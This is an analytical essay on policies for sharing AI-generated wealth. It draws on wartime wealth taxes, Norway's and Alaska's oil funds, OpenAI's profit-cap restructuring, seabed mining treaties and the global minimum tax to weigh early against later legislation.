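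Scheve and Stasavage think that fairness, not just the need for money, explains why governments at war took so much more from the rich. States forced young men to risk their lives, while older and richer people stayed at home and often profited from war contracts. Politicians on the left demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. On this view, people support heavy taxes on the rich when they believe that the state has favored the rich and that a tax can compensate for it. This argument became less persuasive as the wars grew more distant and armies came to rely more on technology than on large numbers of soldiers.

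This gives more reason to suspect that the rise in British taxes that Acemoglu and Robinson describe was due more to the First World War than to the spread of the vote.

Scheve and Stasavage's evidence covers 20 countries and 200 years, but most of it comes from the two world wars, so the sample is smaller than it appears. A top rate is also a poor measure of revenue if it applies to only a few people or if they can avoid it. And the United States raised its top rate in peacetime, from 25% to 63% in 1932 and then to 79% in 1936. The Great Depression seems to have led to those increases, which inequality alone had not brought about.

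If AI's gains arrive without a mass war, people who want to wait can't assume that voters will respond to extreme inequality by taxing it away. Even a future war might not lead to such taxes, because an army of drones would need few conscripts. But the finding is also a problem for people who want to act early, because legislators who want to pass a large tax in 2027 have no mass war and, so far, no depression to build support for it. If it takes a crisis to pass such a tax, the best chance may come in the middle of the transition, while employers still need many workers.

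Both groups can use the fairness explanation, because states also favor the rich in peacetime. Labour made such an argument for its 1997 windfall tax, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a similar one about AI companies' use of the public's work as training data. Public subsidies and export deals could also support one. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, voters may respond better to the claim that AI companies owe them something than to the claim that the owners have too much. Supporters of Proposition 40 relied heavily on what hospitals needed and what billionaires could afford, but they also argued that billionaires had benefited from doing business in California.

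### Support from Sanders and Trump

Senator Sanders and President Trump, whom Chalfant (2026) calls an unusual duo in *Debatable*, are both interested in public stakes in AI companies. Their shared interest suggests that the idea doesn't have to become a partisan fight, and support from a Republican president would remove one of the main obstacles to a federal law.

But Sanders and Trump haven't agreed on a law. Sanders would take half of each company whether or not its owners consent, while Trump could claim success with a small voluntary donation. The owners might gladly make that donation to avoid losing half of their companies.

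Senators from both parties told Chalfant they had doubts. Mike Rounds, a Republican, feared that the government would tie itself to one company and a better one would come along. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, worried that companies without a government stake would expect to lose bids for federal contracts. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opposed "big government owning Big Tech" but was more open to a sovereign wealth fund. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, liked Sanders's idea, though. Hawley's distinction may matter most, because a fund that held shares across the whole economy could appeal to people who would reject a 50% stake in OpenAI.

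Opponents can block wealth sharing even when the idea is popular by finding enough people who dislike each particular bill. They did this in California, where the governor supported a national billionaire tax but campaigned against the one on the ballot.

Opinion polls should therefore carry limited weight. In a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% of Americans supported a universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, including 65% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans. About 80% of the supporters wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. People gave those answers years before ChatGPT, and before anyone had spent money telling them that an AI tax would threaten their pensions.

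## Does an early law last?

Even if the owners of AI can't stop a law for sharing its wealth from passing now, they may be powerful enough to undo it later. Australia's mining tax lasted two years. Norway, Alaska and OpenAI each made rules about sharing wealth before most of it arrived, and only part of each rule survived.

### Norway acted in stages

Supporters of early laws often cite Norway's oil fund as an example of simple foresight, but the government created the fund long after it claimed the oil. The claim came before Esso tapped the North Sea's reserves. Huang and Manning reverse this order, writing that Esso tapped the reserves in 1967 and that the government then claimed the oil.

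| Date | Step | State of the oil industry |
|---|---|---|
| May 1963 | The government claims the seabed and its resources | No exploration wells |
| April 1965 | First licensing round, with ordinary company tax | No oil found |
| December 1969 | Phillips reports the Ekofisk discovery | One of the largest offshore fields ever found |
| 1972 | Norway founds a state oil company and adopts the principle of a 50% state share in each license | One year of production |
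| June 1975 | Parliament adds a special tax of 25% | Oil prices have roughly quadrupled |
| June 1990 | Parliament creates the fund | 19 years of production |
| May 1996 | First real deposit | 25 years of production |

In 1958 Norway's geological survey told the foreign ministry that it could rule out oil off the Norwegian coast, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Norway's petroleum history*. A large gas discovery in the Netherlands changed people's minds a year later. In 1962 Phillips offered $160,000 a month for permission to explore Norway's part of the North Sea. The government refused to give one company the whole area and claimed the seabed in May 1963. This cost almost nothing because no private investor owned the seabed, whereas investors already own the AI companies.

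Norway's government wanted companies to explore for oil, so in 1965 it taxed them like any other industry, at about 50% of profits. A special tax in 1975 raised the rate on additional profits to 75.8%. Gjerde recounts in *Tax protest from Amoco* that Phillips, Shell and others objected that they had made binding agreements about tax rates in 1965. The government replied that parliament could not have promised a particular rate forever. Chevron stayed out of the next licensing round, and Amoco canceled a small field that nobody has developed since. Parliament passed the tax almost unanimously anyway, and the 1975 act is still the basis of Norway's oil taxation, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*.

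Norway imposed its special tax after the gains appeared, against the wishes of some of the world's largest companies, which supports waiting to legislate. But the state's early claim to the oil helped, because the committee behind the tax argued that income from the resource belonged to its owner, the state. It also helped that the companies couldn't move the oil field elsewhere.

Norway then had to defend the tax against avoidance. Only 1.7% of the capital in Amoco's Norwegian subsidiary was equity. The subsidiary ran mostly on loans from its parent company in Delaware and deducted the interest from its taxable profit. The tax office rejected some of the deductions, and in 1989 a court in Oslo made Amoco pay about 130 million kroner. AI companies could use loans between subsidiaries in the same way. If the tax office couldn't win such cases, a sharing law could stay in force for decades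 and still collect little.

The official timeline in Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history* traces the idea of a fund to 1963. But the manager's chief executive, Slyngstad (2013), said in *The Lehmkuhl Lecture 2013* that a government committee first suggested a fund in 1983 and doubted that politicians would manage to save the money. For several years after the 1990 law, the government paid its oil revenue into the fund and took all of it out again to cover the budget deficit. In *Learning by Failing*, the economic historian Einar Lie traces the fund's design to earlier policy failures, not to a master plan.

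By the end of 2012, about two thirds of the Norwegian state's oil income had gone into its oil fund. The 1990 law that set up the fund accomplished little for six years and then worked, which is modest evidence for setting up a fund before there is money to save. It is not evidence that Norway planned the fund before finding oil.

### Alaska protected the savings better than the payments

Alaskans created their fund earlier in their oil boom. In 1976, the year before the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay opened, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The state must put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease rents and similar income into the fund, and can use the capital only for investments. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save for future generations and to stop the government from wasting the large revenues it expected. He originally proposed saving only 10%, but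 of a broader base that included production taxes.

The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the fund's investment income. In 1980 the legislature created a dividend that would have paid long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. The first payments, of $1,000 per person, followed in 1982.

To calculate the dividend, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and sets aside half of that for residents. This comes to 52.5% of an average year's income. In 2016 the formula produced about $1.362 billion, which implies an average income of about $2.6 billion a year.

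In 2016, Alaska had a large budget deficit because oil prices had fallen. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, leaving $695.65 million, and each eligible resident received $1,022. Walker disliked the veto but saw no choice, according to *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017).

A state senator and two former legislators sued. Under the amendment, the fund's income goes into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that these words let the legislature commit the income to dividends permanently, so that the governor could not veto them. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally bans reserving state revenue for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for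 money coming out. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

The capital is safer than the dividend because politicians can't spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. A governor can cut the dividend with a veto and the support of just over a quarter of the legislators, since overriding the veto takes three quarters. The dividend also competes for money with schools, roads and other public services whenever the state runs short.

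For more than three decades, the formula had looked like a guarantee because politicians kept following it. After the ruling, they were free to change the yearly amount, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reported. But they kept the dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024, according to Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer who wants to put revenue from an AI tax into a similar national fund.

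### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest precedent from AI is a company's promise, not a law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Later investors negotiated their own caps, and by 2021 Sam Altman was describing the cap as "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI warned at the start that it might update the structure as the world changed.

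The cap had little effect while OpenAI was small. If the company was worth $3 billion when the first investors bought in, they would have reached the cap when it was worth about $300 billion, or somewhat more if later investors diluted their stakes. In October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion, OpenAI removed the caps and gave everyone ordinary stock.

In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

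The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees the change as a broken promise. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion. OpenAI said it needed a normal structure to raise money, but Mowshowitz replies that it could have offered uncapped shares to new investors and left the old caps in place. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues against the restructuring by quoting Altman, who said in 2020 that all future value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

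OpenAI's defense is that circumstances had changed. Altman wrote that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors (OpenAI, 2025). AI had also become far more expensive to build. The chair of OpenAI's board added in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now has a way to obtain major resources before human-level AI arrives, and that it has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

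The nonprofit's wealth on paper grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But it gave away only about $41 million that year.

Whether the exchange was fair depends largely on how successful OpenAI becomes. The columnist Matt Levine, whom Mowshowitz cites, estimated that the investors' caps added up to $272 billion. Suppose that figure is right and investors would have collected their money first. If the company paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the caps but would get $78 billion from a 26% stake. If the payout were $1 trillion, it would have received $728 billion under the caps but would get $260 billion from the stake.

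On these figures, the caps were worth more to the nonprofit once payouts passed about $370 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate is too low, which would raise that threshold, and the warrant could recover some of the loss if the share price rose enough. Still, the nonprofit gave up much of its claim on enormous success, which was the main reason to have a cap, in exchange for more security if success was moderate.

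The public could do little about it. Nobody had received a payment under the cap, and ordinary people had no contract to enforce. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they oversee charities, and OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after talks with them. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Mowshowitz considers these powers about as good as anyone could have hoped for, but expects the company to keep trying to weaken them.

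The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of stock, so it could sell all its ordinary shares (a 26% stake) and still choose the company's directors, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. However, when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's formal control may not help the public much if the same people run both organizations.

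### Who controls the capital?

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give citizens. More control could make an arrangement last longer, because citizens would depend less on someone else continuing to pay them.

| Arrangement | What citizens have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners can stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash, and a vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | Politicians can cut the payments, and companies can leave |
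| Public wealth fund | Shares that the state holds for them | The state can misuse the shares or spend the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | People may sell their shares or fail to vote together |
| Basic capital with off switches | Machines that they can shut down | Accidents or attacks could stop vital equipment |

A public fund that owns shares in a company gives citizens more control than a basic income. The fund keeps its rights as a shareholder if the company moves abroad, whereas a government that only taxes the company may lose the revenue. The fund can also vote on how the company behaves.

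Universal basic capital pays dividends directly to citizens rather than through the state, so a future government can't simply keep them. But a large fund that actively votes its shares may influence companies more than millions of small shareholders. Trammell and Ho therefore treat control as having several dimensions, and accept that a well-run democratic fund might sometimes give citizens more control than direct ownership would.

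Off switches go further because they give citizens physical power as well as legal rights, so people wouldn't have to rely on courts. But a foreign government might hack the switches, or a small group might use them for blackmail. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks are immense and include the idea mainly to show where the reasoning leads.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not be enough to pay everyone cash and let them buy as much capital as they want. First, people who are used to living on wages may save too little. Second, a state can invest in private companies that small savers can't, and could probably install off switches more cheaply. Third, who owns capital affects other people. If a rich person could build an army of self-copying drones, widespread ownership would make everyone safer, but an individual seller has little reason to consider this. A law might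 therefore have to restrict sales, even though that would make the shares less useful to people who need money now.

Alaska fits the ranking, since the capital in its public fund proved safer than the cash payments. Norway's fund owned shares in more than 8,000 companies by 2013, so its income no longer depended on any one company staying in Norway. OpenAI shows the risk of relying on an intermediary, because the nonprofit's board voted unanimously for the restructuring even though the nonprofit already controlled the company.

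### Constitutions, private property and large groups of recipients

Entrenchment (making a rule hard to repeal) protected the capital in Alaska's Permanent Fund. Norway's fund has lasted under an ordinary law, so entrenchment isn't always necessary. Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule that limits spending from the fund to its expected return after inflation, originally about 4% a year. The rule works as long as the major parties want to keep it.

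A US constitutional amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. A sharing law with that much support would need little protection from its opponents, at least at first. Easier procedures protect a law less, and both sides can use them, as wealthy Californians showed when they financed Proposition 42. Entrenchment could also limit how much a government may take, which would help investors and ease the problem of time inconsistency.

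Private ownership also protects people because the Constitution bans the government from taking property without payment. That ban might obstruct Senator Sanders's levy, but it would help citizens keep their shares once they owned them. A government that wanted the shares back would probably have to pay for them, whereas it could cancel a basic income by changing a law. But the government could still tax the dividends heavily, and companies could stop paying them.

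A large group of recipients can defend a program at elections. Alaska's dividend goes to nearly every resident, which probably helps explain why it still exists, but this didn't prevent the 2016 cut. OpenAI's cap had promised money to all of humanity but never paid anyone, so nobody lost a check when the cap disappeared. Small early payments may therefore be worth making even if they barely affect anyone's income, much as the windfall clause's lowest bracket is meant to establish a habit of paying.

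All these protections depend on courts or elections. Norwegians and Alaskans still had both when the oil money arrived, and employers still needed their labor. Their experience shows that a sharing rule can survive a great deal of new wealth, but not whether it would survive if most people lost their economic value and a few owners controlled the machines. People who want to legislate before transformative AI fear that situation most.

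### When a rule is too hard to change

The delegates who wrote Alaska's constitution called earmarking "a fiscal evil". They wanted every program to compete for money each year, so that politicians would have to decide what mattered most. In 1976, opponents of the Permanent Fund warned that the state might be unable to use much of its money in an emergency. Supporters answered that future legislatures could decide how to use the income. The compromise secured the state's savings and gave it money for emergencies, but it also let politicians cut the dividend paid to residents.

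Norway also benefited from being able to change its rules. Parliament raised the special tax again in 1980, bringing the rate on additional oil profits to 85.8%. If it had been bound to the 1965 approach of charging only ordinary company tax, the rate would have been 50.8%. But a permanent rate of 85.8% would have caused trouble after the price of oil fell to $10 a barrel in 1986. The government cut the rate to 80.8% that year to keep companies exploring. The rate has been 78% since 1992, although the split between company tax and special tax has changed.

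Legislators know even less about the future of AI. If they wrote a token tax into a constitution in 2027, they might protect a tax base that Growiec and colleagues expect to shrink relative to the economy. If Altman is right that the profit cap suited a world with one dominant AI company, a permanent cap could have made it harder for OpenAI to compete. Mowshowitz's proposal to keep the cap only for old investors might have avoided this.

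It therefore makes more sense to entrench the public's ownership than a detailed tax schedule. A constitution could also guarantee residents a minimum share of a fund's income and leave the rest to the legislature. In Alaska in 2016, a guarantee of a quarter of an average year's income would have allowed Walker's entire cut, while a guarantee of half would have blocked most of it and forced the state to find about $600 million elsewhere.

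## Do national laws share the gains with other countries?

Alaska pays its oil dividend only to Alaskans, and a national law for sharing AI wealth would normally pay only that nation's residents. Senator Sanders's fund is meant to pay out $350 billion a year, or $1,029 per American. The same money would be about $43 each if it were divided among everyone on Earth. American AI companies earn money from customers abroad, who can't vote in American elections and whose governments mostly can't tax the companies' owners.

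The argument for legislating first is that people should secure a share while employers still need them. Garment workers in Bangladesh have some bargaining power today because foreign buyers want cheap clothes. But that power can win them higher wages at most, because they don't vote for the legislators who could tax the leading AI companies. They would lose even that power if robots could do the sewing.

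### How machines could end catch-up growth

Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries could import equipment and methods that rich countries already had, and each new machine made an underused workforce much more productive. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its strength lay in growing rice. It built factories instead, exported cheap manufactured goods and gradually moved on to more complex products.

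Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could close this route. A country that mainly sells cheap labor would earn less for its exports once machines could do the same work. It could become poorer in absolute terms even as the world became richer overall.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens in their model, where world output is *K*<sup>*α*</sup> × *L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *α* is the capital share. Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 units of labor, and half of the labor is in poor countries that own no capital. With a capital share of 40%, the world produces 132 and the poor countries earn 39.6. Automation then raises the capital share to 50%. World output grows 7% to 141, but the poor countries' income falls 11% to 35.4.

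The loss isn't inevitable. If the world had 1,000 units of capital instead of 200, the same change would raise the poor countries' income by about 5%, because the extra output would outweigh labor's smaller share of it. Korinek and Stiglitz also accept that higher returns would lead investors to build more machines. In the simplest version of the model, this eventually leaves workers better off. But if land or minerals are scarce, their owners may take the gains instead, and people who live close to subsistence can't wait long for wages to recover.

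Trammell and Patel consider full automation, when a large workforce no longer attracts investment. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would keep earning about a twentieth as much per person. Both countries might become far richer than today, but the poorer one would stop catching up.

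Within one country, a legislature can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global system exists for doing this, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. The home countries of large technology companies also share in their foreign profits, which gives those countries a reason to defend the companies against foreign regulators.

People in poor countries could still gain from using AI, for example through better medical care or farming advice. Korinek and Stiglitz see promise in this. It requires no transfer of money from abroad, but farmers who get excellent advice would still need buyers for their crops.

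### What a country can do alone

The simplest option is to tax AI services when residents buy them. Korinek and Lockwood note that existing sales tax and value-added tax systems could collect the money. A government has little need to hurry, because it can raise the rate whenever spending on AI grows. But the country's own residents would bear most of the tax. If they spend $1 billion a year on foreign AI, a 15% tax raises up to $150 million, mainly by making AI more expensive for them. The tax would also raise less if residents lost their jobs.

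A digital services tax charges the seller a percentage of the revenue it earns from users in a country, even if it has no office there. A 3% tax on $1 billion of sales would raise $30 million. A company with large monopoly profits might absorb part of the tax instead of raising prices.

The company's home government may retaliate, though. Canada dropped a 3% digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A poorer country would find it even harder to resist such pressure. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that recent trade agreements with the United States already contain rules that suit big technology companies and may be difficult to change later. A country can therefore wait to introduce the tax, but it should not sign away the right to do so.

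The payoff from buying shares depends much more on acting early. Suppose a country of 50 million people invests $1 billion in AI companies, or $20 per person. If the shares rise tenfold, the investment is worth $200 per person. If the country waits until after the rise, the same $1 billion buys only a tenth as many shares. But a poor country that borrowed to buy near a peak could end up with large debts and shares worth little.

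Foreign shareholders also depend on laws they can't vote on. The Sanders levy would dilute every existing owner, so a Kenyan pension fund with 0.1% of an American AI company would end up with 0.05%, while the dividends on the new public shares would go to Americans. Governments can freeze foreign holdings too, as the United States and its allies did with Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

Countries with cheap energy can bargain over data centers. American companies are building them in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there, according to Trammell and Patel. Few countries can expect to get rich this way, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

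A company can't move a data center after building it, so the host country could raise taxes later, as Norway did with oil. But the chips become outdated within a few years, and the company can install the next ones elsewhere. A government that wants a share of the revenue or computing power would probably do better to put it in the original contract, although the company can still choose another country before construction.

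Data can lose its bargaining value even faster. A hospital system that lets an AI company copy its records can't later threaten to withhold them, so it has to ask for payment before handing them over. Many countries are too small to negotiate alone with companies whose market value exceeds their national output. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that these countries negotiate together, as European countries do through the European Union.

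### A treaty that came before the mining

Countries have tried to agree on sharing wealth before anyone earned it. By the 1970s, companies hoped to collect lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese from the deep ocean floor, mostly outside any country's waters. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. Its terms were ambitious:

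- A company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one of them for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
- If the Enterprise couldn't buy the mining technology it needed on the open market, the company had to supply it on fair commercial terms.
- Governments had to provide loans and guarantees for the Enterprise's first mine.
- The company could choose to pay 5% of the value of its minerals for ten years and 12% after that. Alternatively, it could pay a lower charge plus a share of its profits, which reached 70% on the most profitable part in later years.
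- Limits on production protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

A mine with sales of $1 billion a year that chose the simple charge would have owed $50 million a year at first and $120 million a year from the eleventh year.

The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries didn't ratify. To bring them in, governments negotiated a second agreement in 1994, shortly before the convention took effect. It kept the reserved sites but dropped the technology requirement, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also replaced the payment rates with a promise that payments would be fair and similar to those for mining on land. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty.

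More than 40 years after the convention, opponents call seabed mining an untested, speculative industry, and the United States is licensing it under its own law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had obtained exploration rights through the treaty system with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors, but in 2025 it applied to the US government instead. Conservation groups sued in September 2026 after the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the company's exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

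The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December on an exploration license and a commercial permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In the opinion article *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, James (2026) objects that the United States is letting companies bypass UN protections. The International Seabed Authority's secretary-general argued in 2025 that no country may mine the international seabed unilaterally.

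The American law once taxed seabed minerals at 0.75% of their value. Congress created the tax in 1980, along with a trust fund so that the United States could share the revenue with other countries under a future treaty. The tax expired ten years later, when there was still no mining to tax.

The 1982 terms were generous partly because nobody yet had any mining profits to give up. But the industrial countries already knew their companies had the technology, so they could guess who would pay. The argument that people accept fair rules more easily before they know who will win therefore applies only weakly here. It is also weak between countries for AI, because the United States and China already know they have the leading companies. We can't tell from the seabed case whether rich countries would have kept paying once mining became profitable.

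### A minimum tax that came after the profits moved

Governments agreed on a global minimum corporate tax in 2021, after multinational companies had been reporting profits in low-tax countries for decades. The tax applies to groups with annual revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in each country where they report profits. The first countries began applying it in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, coordinates the rules.

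Suppose a company reports €1 billion of profit in a tax haven and pays €50 million there, a rate of 5%. It owes a top-up of 10 percentage points, or €100 million. Three kinds of government can collect it, in this order:

1. The haven, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. The country where the parent company is based, if the haven doesn't collect.
3. Other countries where the group operates, if the parent's country doesn't collect either.

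Havens therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, because the money they refuse to collect goes to another government. The rules exempt some profit based on payroll and the value of buildings and equipment. The exemption for equipment will eventually be 5% of its value. If the company had €4 billion of data centers in the haven and hardly any workers, this would exempt €200 million of profit and cut the top-up to €80 million. Companies in an automated economy would have far more equipment to claim the exemption for.

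Some low-tax countries now collect large sums. Ireland expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The 2027 figure is about €900 per resident. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Speck asks whether the tax is working as intended or will lead countries to compete for companies in other ways, such as new tax incentives.

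This does little for a country that only buys the companies' products. An AI company that reported all its profits in the United States and paid the normal 21% rate would owe no top-up tax anywhere, however much it earned from customers in Nigeria.

American companies have also escaped part of the tax. In 2025 a draft of President Trump's tax bill included what critics called a "revenge tax" to retaliate against foreign taxes on American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent persuaded the other rich democracies in the Group of Seven to exempt American companies in exchange for dropping the revenge tax, according to the transport publication TTNews. American officials argued that these companies already faced minimum taxes at home.

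The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a version of this in January 2026. According to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), American groups can opt out of top-ups by the parent's country and by other countries for financial years that start in 2026 or later. They still owe domestic top-ups. If the company in the example were American and the haven didn't collect the €100 million, no other country could collect it under the global rules, though American minimum taxes might recover some of it.

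The countries with these rules have committed to implementing the exemption, but Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that writing it into their own laws will take time. The deal includes a later review of whether competition remains fair. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents domestic top-ups as a main protection for local tax revenue, especially in developing countries. The exemption makes passing a domestic top-up tax more urgent for a poor country that hosts a lightly taxed subsidiary of an American AI company, because other governments may no longer collect the money.

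The minimum tax is evidence that countries can agree on a tax after companies have become rich and moved their profits. Agreement was easier because many governments were losing revenue and each could gain by joining. But the United States weakened the tax after it took effect, much as it had helped weaken the seabed terms before any mining began. In both cases, US bargaining power seems to have mattered more than the date of the agreement.

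### Agreements that could still reach AI profits

The other half of the 2021 deal would have done more for countries without AI companies. It covered very large, very profitable multinationals and would have let their customers' countries tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. If an AI company had $200 billion of revenue and $120 billion of profit, the rule would exclude the first $20 billion of profit, and customers' countries could tax $25 billion of the remaining $100 billion. A country with 0.5% of the sales could tax $125 million, which would raise about $31 million at a 25% rate.

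This half has never taken effect. The treaty to carry it out needed ratification by countries that are home to most of the affected companies, which in practice gave the United States a veto. Countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

Korinek and Stiglitz discuss a broader version that would divide a multinational's entire worldwide profit among countries by formula. The choice of formula could matter as much as the tax rate. If the formula counted only sales, a country with 2% of the world's people but 0.2% of the company's sales could tax only 0.2% of the profit.

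United Nations members are negotiating a separate tax convention. By September 2026 they had formal drafts of three legally binding agreements and about a year left before their deadline, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). One agreement covers taxes on services sold across borders, which could include AI. The sixth round of talks falls just after November 28, according to Tax Justice Network's *Tax Justice in Nairobi* (2026). In *The UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation Protocols* (2026), the South African Institute of International Affairs sees a chance for African countries to win fairer taxing rights.

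These talks are early because AI companies still earn little in most poor countries. But the United States walked out in February 2025, and a convention binds only the countries that join it. Members could still agree to tax AI services that American companies sell to their residents. They would then face the same threat of retaliation as Canada, though punishing dozens of countries at once would be harder.

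In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. The money would come from voluntary contributions, so the fund would be a form of aid and wouldn't give anyone a legal claim on AI profits. If it reached its target, it would have less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world.

Other proposals would share the gains themselves. The windfall clause was meant to benefit people everywhere, and Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a basic income paid equally to everyone in the world. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries will become even more valuable after full automation, but call the hope for it "utopian".
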